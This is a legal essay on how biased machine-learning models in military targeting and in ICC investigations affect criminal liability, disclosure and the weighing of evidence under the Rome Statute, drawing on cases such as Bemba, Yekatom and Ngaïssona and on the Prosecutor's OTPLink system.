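Milaninia's argument about blame starts from Article 30 of the Rome Statute, which allows judges to convict only people who acted with intent and knowledge, unless another rule provides otherwise. For a consequence such as a civilian's death, the accused must have meant to cause it or known that it would occur in the ordinary course of events. Recklessness, in which someone sees a risk and accepts it, is not enough. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) cites the case of the Congolese militia leader Germain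 Katanga, in which the Court declined to extend liability to reckless conduct.

A commander today almost certainly knows that models may be biased. But Milaninia argues that commanders can foresee this only in general terms, and do not know that a given model will mistake particular people for fighters. He finds support in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose troops murdered, raped and looted in the Central African Republic. The International Criminal Court convicted Bemba in 2016, and its Appeals Chamber acquitted him in 2018 by three votes to two. Two of the majority judges wrote in a separate opinion that awareness of a "generic risk" of crimes was not enough.

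The two judges' opinion supports Milaninia only by analogy, because Bemba's case concerned command responsibility, under which a military commander can be guilty of failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes that he should have known about. That standard is easier to meet than Article 30, which helps Milaninia's argument. If a generic risk is not enough to convict a negligent commander, it should not be enough to convict someone accused of intending an attack on civilians. But the opinion does not bind later benches, and a model is not a subordinate who commits crimes.

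Milaninia also assumes that models keep learning after deployment, which would make their errors harder to foresee. But developers often fix a model's settings before release, and its behaviour then stays the same until somebody installs a new version. Wartime conditions can still change, though. SIPRI cites evidence that the share of people with disabilities may rise from around 16 per cent in peacetime to 30 per cent during conflict, so a model trained on pre-war data could become less reliable even if the software stays the same. Suppliers may also update their systems during the fighting, so part of Milaninia's concern remains.

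The gap is narrower than he suggests, though, because testers can measure the errors of a model with fixed settings. If the commander in the example had seen the table and still ordered attacks on all 290 people, it would be hard to argue that the risk was merely generic. A commander who had seen only the 98 per cent score would have a much better defence. Armies therefore have an unfortunate legal incentive not to break down their test results by group.

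The error rate reported for Lavender, about 10 percent, is a harder case. An officer who approved 1,000 names would have been almost certain that around 100 were wrong, but could still have believed that each man was probably a militant. A prosecutor has to prove that particular attacks were crimes, and it is unclear how judges would treat someone who knew roughly how many names were wrong but not which ones.

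A state's responsibility does not depend on a commander's guilt. SIPRI explains that a negligent failure to take reasonable steps may be enough to breach the duty of precautions, without proof that anyone intended the harm. Acting on a flawed recommendation without considering bias or verifying the target further is also a breach. General awareness of bias could therefore help to show that the state broke the law, even though it may be too little to convict a commander. Similarly, after the Kunduz strike, US investigators found that some of those involved had violated the law of armed conflict, and the military disciplined 16 people, but no one faced criminal charges.

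### Is there really a gap?

Heller does not think autonomous weapons create a special problem. A soldier who honestly mistakes a civilian vehicle for an enemy tank commits no war crime either, so a gap in accountability for machines matters only if it is larger than the one that already exists for people. He expects machines to make fewer mistakes. He may be right, but Bo points out that there are no good statistics on human targeting errors to compare with. She accepts that the law already leaves many deaths unpunished but objects to treating this as inevitable. As people move from attacking to supervising, she expects prosecutors to turn to failures of oversight and to whether the accused could foresee the risk.

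That would not close the gap entirely, as Bo's earlier work shows. *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021) examines indiscriminate attacks by people working with semi-autonomous weapons or AI support. According to the Asser Institute's summary, *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, even a standard based on accepting a risk would not be met in most cases. Working with a machine changes what people can perceive, so they may never recognise the particular risk that a court would say they accepted.

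Failures of oversight are also difficult to prosecute. *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, explains that treating a failure to act as equivalent to committing the crime seems to work only for crimes defined by their result. Additional Protocol I defines unlawful attacks partly by the death or serious injury they cause, but the Rome Statute punishes the conduct of directing or launching the attack, which is awkward to apply to someone who merely failed to stop a machine.

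Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, use the Gaza conflict as a case study and want judges to adapt command responsibility and the rules on accomplices. They see this as an alternative to strict liability, which would let a court convict without proof of a guilty mind. Adapting the existing rules is more realistic because Article 30 firmly requires a guilty mind.

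No court had tried anyone over an attack with an autonomous weapon or AI-assisted targeting when Bo wrote in May 2025. One possible test is the Court's November 2024 warrants against the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. The warrants include an allegation that the two men are responsible as civilian superiors for intentional attacks on civilians, according to Opinio Juris' *Netanyahu and Gallant ICC Arrest Warrants* (2024). The Rome Statute requires that such a superior knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. If software played a part in those attacks, a written report of its error rate might matter more than any expert's explanation of how it worked.

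### The companies that supply the software

If commanders know too little about a model to be guilty, its makers may know more. ICRC's *Collaboration without over-reliance* (2026) describes growing agreement among states that early decisions, such as the choice of training data, affect whether an armed force can use a system lawfully. It warns that states may then rely too heavily on suppliers to deliver software that complies with the law. Milaninia concentrates on states and commanders, but by October 2026 the discussion had turned to companies. ICRC's *Contemporary accomplices* (2026) considers whether providers of AI targeting systems could be criminally liable under the Rome Statute.

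The accused would have to be an executive or engineer rather than the company. Hassan and Osman, in *AI-Based Autonomous Weapons and Individual Criminal Responsibility*, think Article 25(3)(c) of the treaty already offers a solution, because it covers people who provide the means for a crime. They consider it highly likely that those who facilitate crimes by autonomous weapons would be responsible. This seems too optimistic, because the provision requires that the person helped "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. A supplier who knows that a model performs badly on one community, but sells it for profit, may have no such purpose.

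A neighbouring provision, Article 25(3)(d), can cover someone who intentionally contributes to a group's crime, knowing that the group intends to commit it. That could include a supplier who keeps a system running for an army that the supplier knows is deliberately attacking civilians. The provision would be of little use in the situation that worries Milaninia, where a commander trusts a biased model and kills civilians by mistake. If the commander lacked the necessary intent, there may be no crime for the supplier to have contributed to.

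## What would biased models mean for investigations and trials at the International Criminal Court?

Milaninia imagines a model that ranks crimes in Afghanistan by what people have put online about them. Citing separate sources, he puts English at over 30 per cent of online content and Dari, one of the country's two main languages, at about 3 per cent. The model would therefore tend to rank crimes that people discuss in English above crimes against villagers who post in Dari or Pashto, or who have no internet connection. An office that has the resources for only a few investigations might then choose the wrong ones.

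Milaninia's figure for Dari is too high because his source counts every website in Persian. Dari is the Afghan form of Persian, but Iran has about twice as many people as Afghanistan and far more internet users, so most of these sites are probably Iranian. Even Persian as a whole had fallen to 1.1 per cent of websites by December 2025, according to W3Techs' *Comparison of the usage statistics of Persian for websites* (2025). His figure for English falls between two rival estimates. W3Techs' *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) puts English at 60 per cent of websites in January 2021. The research group OBDILCI argued in *Indicators for the Presence of Language on the Internet* (2021) that W3Techs greatly overstated the share, partly by counting multilingual sites as English only, and that the true figure was probably below 25 per cent.

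None of these numbers quite measures the language people use when they post about crimes in Afghanistan. W3Techs' *Distribution of content languages among websites that use Afghanistan as server location* (2026) comes a little closer, with 56 per cent English, 28 per cent Pashto and 15 per cent Persian. But a witness with a phone is more likely to post on social media than on a website of their own.

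The argument survives the wrong figure, because it needs only a model that handles some languages worse than others. Suppose that an attack in Kabul and another in Helmand each lead to 100 posts. Sixty of the Kabul posts are in English, but only five of the Helmand ones. If the model recognises 90 per cent of relevant posts in English and 30 per cent of the rest, it finds

Kabul: 0.9 × 60 + 0.3 × 40 = 66 posts

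Helmand: 0.9 × 5 + 0.3 × 95 = 33 posts.

The Kabul attack scores twice as high as the Helmand one, although people wrote about both equally often. Any reporting bias would add to this gap. The missing Helmand posts do exist, so a model that processes Pashto better could find them.

### Sexual violence in the data

A ranking of this kind would probably also push down sexual violence, which many victims never report. The US Army survey study found this even among soldiers. McDermott, Koenig and Murray (2021), in *Open Source Information’s Blind Spots*, warn that online investigations are more likely to overlook certain crimes, regions and groups of people.

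Silence is only part of the reason. Citizen Evidence Lab's *Guide To Conducting Effective Online Inquiries (Part One)* (2021) cites work by Alexa Koenig and Ulic Egan, who found that people do post about sexual violence, but often in coded language that researchers don't know to look for. An investigator who learns the local slang can find those posts, but a model trained on posts that earlier researchers collected would learn the explicit terms and still miss the coded ones.

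Missing records could also weaken a case that reaches trial. In July 2025 the Court convicted Alfred Yekatom and Patrice-Edouard Ngaïssona, leaders of the Anti-Balaka militias in the Central African Republic. The judges found that a 19-year-old woman had been raped during an attack on the town of Bossangoa, but did not convict Ngaïssona of it. Heinze (2025) explains in *The Trial Judgment in Yekatom and Ngaïssona* that the judges thought he was virtually certain that attacks on Muslim civilians would lead to killings and forced displacement, but not that they would lead to rape. There is no sign that software had anything to do with this. But a prosecutor may need evidence of earlier rapes to prove that a leader knew rape would follow, and a dataset that leaves them out makes his knowledge harder to prove.

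### The duty to look for innocence

Article 54(1) of the Rome Statute requires the Prosecutor to investigate "incriminating and exonerating circumstances equally". Milaninia doubts that network-mapping software fits this duty. The software uses phone records, messages and contact lists to link people who communicate with each other, usually to work out who led a group. A call between a militia commander and a politician produces the same link whether the politician ordered an attack or urged the commander to cancel it.

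A tool that reads the messages could still be biased. Suppose that a suspect's files contain 100 incriminating messages and 100 exonerating ones, and that developers trained the model mostly on messages that had helped to convict people. It might find 90 of the incriminating messages but only 50 of the exonerating ones. An investigator would then see 140 genuine messages, 64 per cent of them incriminating.

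Evidence of innocence may also never reach the internet. In the Centre for Information Resilience's *The challenges of open source research in conflict zones*, an investigator says that Ukrainians are afraid to post footage of a moving convoy because either side might accuse them of spying. They are presumably more willing to post pictures of a bombed house. If a convoy had stopped beside that house, footage of that military target might not be online, and a model would have only pictures of the damage to analyze.

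The duty to look for exonerating circumstances is hard to enforce. Defence lawyers in *Yekatom and Ngaïssona* alleged that people had fabricated evidence about child soldiers and that the prosecution had failed to investigate the signs of fraud. They asked the judges to exclude the evidence, partly on the basis of Article 54(1). The judges refused. They held that the duty applied only at the investigation stage, a view Heinze calls controversial. They also found no causal link between any breach and the collection of the evidence.

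Both points would make it harder for a defendant to challenge a biased model. The Office might keep using the model to search for evidence during the trial, when on this reading the duty no longer applies. The main harm would be the prosecution's failure to collect some evidence, and excluding the evidence it did collect would only partly repair that. The child-soldier evidence failed anyway, because at the end of the trial the judges found the four witnesses' documents inauthentic and their stories chronologically impossible.

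### Weighing everything at the end

Article 69(4) gives judges more freedom. It lets them rule on whether evidence is relevant or admissible in light of what it proves and how far it might harm a fair trial. They could exclude a model's output, or accept it and give it little weight. They can rule as the evidence arrives or, as Milaninia advises, treat everything as submitted and assess it together when they decide the case.

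Checking items one by one is a poor way to detect selection bias, because a hundred authentic videos can still give a false picture of a war. Judges who have heard all the witnesses can more easily notice that a village is missing from the evidence. There is also less need to shield the Court's judges from weak evidence, because they are professionals who sit without a jury.

The objection is that the accused has to respond to all the evidence without knowing which items the judges will rely on. *Yekatom and Ngaïssona* involved nearly 20,000 exhibits, and the judges said they had considered every item but might not discuss each one. Heinze fears an "evidentiary black box", in which findings on authenticity, reliability and weight are no longer distinct and the defence cannot dispute evidence effectively. If the evidence comes from software that nobody can explain, the defence understands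 neither how the evidence was produced nor how the judges assessed it. A defendant who first learns from the judgment that a model's ranking mattered has missed the chance to call a statistician at trial.

Irving and Rewald (2025) are more hopeful in *Digital Evidence Before the ICC*. They had warned that end-of-trial rulings left lawyers with too little guidance on digital evidence, but they think the long discussion in this judgment shows that judges can defer their rulings and still explain them. An explanation given at the end of a trial helps lawyers in later cases more than it helps the convicted person.

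Milaninia's preference seems right for the posts and videos that a model finds, but wrong for the model's own conclusions, such as a ranking or a chart of who commanded whom. Under Article 69(4), judges "may" rule, so they can decide early on the model's conclusions and leave the posts and videos until the end.

A stricter provision, Article 69(7), requires judges to exclude evidence obtained by violating the Statute or human rights if the violation casts substantial doubt on the evidence's reliability or if admitting it would seriously damage the integrity of the proceedings. McIntyre and Vialle, in *The Use of AI at the ICC*, suggest that this could cover the output of a tool whose makers violated privacy rights when collecting training data. They think the link between the breach and the evidence should not be hard to show, which looks optimistic after the ruling on the child-soldier evidence.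 Their argument also concerns privacy rather than bias, and a model trained on lawfully collected data can be just as biased.

### What the defence may see

Whether anyone can challenge a model depends on what the prosecution has to hand over:

| Provision | Effect |
|---|---|
| Article 67(2) | The Prosecutor must disclose exculpatory evidence in the Office's possession or control |
| Rule 77 | The defence may inspect material that the Prosecutor holds if, among other grounds, it is material to preparing the defence |
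| Rule 81(1) | A party need not disclose reports, memoranda and other internal documents that it prepared for the case |

A list of search terms or a ranking of documents looks like internal work under Rule 81(1). Milaninia looks for guidance in *Bemba et al.*, a separate case in which the Court convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba and four associates of offences involving the corruption of witnesses. The defence had no automatic right to see the prosecution's requests for assistance, which are letters asking states for evidence. It had to show why they were material to its preparation. By analogy, defence lawyers would have to show why a model's method was material before they could see it.

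In principle, the defence has to show little to obtain material from the prosecution. The Appeals Chamber held in 2008, in the case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, that Rule 77 covers anything relevant to preparing the defence. But defence lawyers may not even know that the prosecution used a model. If they do, they can hardly explain why its results in Pashto matter without knowing which languages it was tested in. A letter to a foreign government is easier to request, because a lawyer can guess roughly what is in it.

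The analogy with letters also has limits. Prosecutors write their own requests for assistance, but they may buy a model from a company, and a supplier's software probably does not count as an internal document that the prosecution prepared. Even if it does not, the defence may gain little, because the prosecution may not have the training data either. McIntyre and Vialle note that companies often keep such data secret, which makes the output hard to contest and threatens equality of arms, the principle that neither side should be at a serious disadvantage. Eric Loomis faced much the same problem when he challenged the use of COMPAS.

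In the ICCBA's *Position Paper*, a working group of the Court's bar association asked the Office in May 2025 to adopt rules on disclosing the algorithms used to select evidence. It also wanted defence teams to have equal access to relevant tools and forensic experts. A routine notice stating the tool's name, the material it searched and its error rates by language would probably be more useful to most lawyers than the code, and would give them something specific to ask about.

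Disclosure helps much less when the model misses the evidence. Suppose the Prosecutor possesses a message that clears the accused, but the model ranks it so low that nobody opens it. Article 67(2) covers evidence that the Prosecutor "believes" to be exculpatory, and nobody has read the message to form that belief. Rule 77 might still cover it if the defence knew to ask.

If the message is still on a website that the model passed over, the Prosecutor does not possess it and breaches no disclosure duty by failing to hand it over. Only the duty to investigate under Article 54(1) remains, with the limits described above. The defence may have to search for the message on its own, so the bar association's request for equal access to tools may matter more than its request for algorithms.

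### A double net

Milaninia does not want investigators to give up on models. He suggests that they could act as a "double net", catching evidence that people overlook because of their own biases. How well this works depends on whether the two miss the same things:

share missed by both = (share that analysts miss) × (share of those that the model also misses).

If analysts miss 20 per cent of the relevant posts and the model misses 20 per cent of those, only 4 per cent go undetected. But if the developers trained the model on posts that the same analysts had marked as relevant, it might miss 80 per cent of what the analysts missed. Adding the model would then only reduce the share of relevant posts missed from 20 to 16 per cent. Coded posts about sexual violence are one example of what both would miss, since the analysts never marked them as relevant.

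Because of automation bias, analysts should also make their own selection before they see the model's. The Office could then give people who know the dialect a random sample of the posts that both the analysts and the model rejected. If they found many relevant posts, the search would be missing too much. These checks cover only the search, and McDermott and colleagues warn that bias can also affect how investigators interpret what they find.

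### The Court's own software

When Milaninia wrote, he knew of no machine learning in the Court's decision-making. Two years later, the Office of the Prosecutor had begun using it to process incoming material. In May 2023 the Office launched OTPLink, a website where victims, witnesses, organisations and governments can submit possible evidence. The Prosecutor, Karim Khan, wrote in *ICC Prosecutor Karim A.A. Khan KC announces launch of advanced evidence submission* that AI and machine learning would give greater insight into submissions and significantly reduce the time needed to review them.

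OTPLink is part of Project Harmony, a larger system for managing evidence that the Office announced in February 2023. Just Security's *Digital Evidence Collection at the Int’l Criminal Court* lists features including automatic translation and transcription, facial identification, image and video analysis, and rapid pattern identification. The European Union paid for much of the work, and Microsoft, Accenture and their joint venture Avanade helped build the tools. In a January 2024 statement about a conference on cybercrime, Khan added plans for data governance and for using AI to improve data integrity.

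OTPLink receives, among other things, the information that outsiders send under Article 15 to persuade the Prosecutor to open an investigation. Software that affects which of these submissions staff read first can influence an investigation at the stage where the legal standard is lowest, though it does not decide whom to charge.

The main safeguard Khan described is a digital chain of custody, a tamper-proof record of how the Office received and handled each file. It protects files from alteration but does not help if the software ranks a file too low. He gave no error rates in either statement and did not explain how staff check what the models set aside. McIntyre and Vialle found no sign in the Office's publications up to October 2023 that it had considered whether its AI tools complied with human rights. They also found no data protection framework on the Court's website. The bar association's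 working group later asked for a protocol or advisory board to vet partnerships with technology companies.

The Afghan hypothetical also resembled problems the Office actually had. OTPLink's interface was only in English in 2023. The Office had earlier posted a form in Dari and Pashto for submissions about Afghanistan, but Just Security reports that few people beyond interested lawyers and organisations knew about it. The Court apparently never advertised it in the country. Better software would not have helped Afghans who had never heard of the form. The same analysis warns that facial identification may work worse for some races, and that a state under investigation could submit altered images, for instance with one uniform swapped for another, to make the models produce wrong results.

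On 3 December 2025 the Office issued a policy on crimes committed by cyber means. According to the American Society of International Law's summary, the policy treats digital evidence as central to investigations and commits the Office to strengthening its technical capacity. Its discussion of AI concerns the technology's role in crimes and who is responsible for them.

### Social media in the courtroom

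The best-known early case involving social-media evidence ended before a trial chamber could examine that evidence. Judges had accepted seven videos as evidence for a warrant against Mahmoud al-Werfalli in 2017, but gunmen killed him in Benghazi on 24 March 2021, six days after Milaninia's article went online, and the Court ended the case in 2022.

*Yekatom and Ngaïssona* now offers much more guidance. The parties submitted about 943 items of Facebook material and 104 items of phone records. The defence argued that judges should presume all the Facebook messages to be misinformation unless proven otherwise. As Irving and Rewald report, the judges refused and assessed the material case by case. They saw no reason to doubt its authenticity, since Facebook had supplied it through the Irish authorities. But they held that it would prove little without a statement or testimony from someone who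 took part in the exchange, wrote the post or otherwise knew about its contents. Facebook's data alone could not establish who wrote a post, and an IP address could not prove where someone was. Judges in earlier cases, such as the trial of the Malian Islamist Al Hassan, had treated authorship and corroboration similarly.

The need for a witness should reassure anyone who fears that the Court will convict people on a model's output alone. It helps less with crimes that a model misses, and it may even make matters worse for remote villages, because investigators are unlikely to look for witnesses to an attack they haven't heard of.

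The ruling on phone records is less reassuring. The judges held that such records can generally be presumed reliable, partly because automated systems produce them in the ordinary course of business and phone companies have an interest in accuracy. The defence can rebut this presumption with specific examples of irregularities. The presumption is sensible for a record showing that one phone called another, although the judges added that such a record doesn't prove who was holding either phone.

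The presumption should not extend to machine-learning models merely because they are also automated. A phone record logs an event, while a model makes an inference that may be wrong more often for one group than another. The defence would also need access to the model to find specific examples of its mistakes, which raises the difficulty with Rule 77 again. The Court seems not to have published a ruling on whether the prosecution must disclose an AI tool or how it works.
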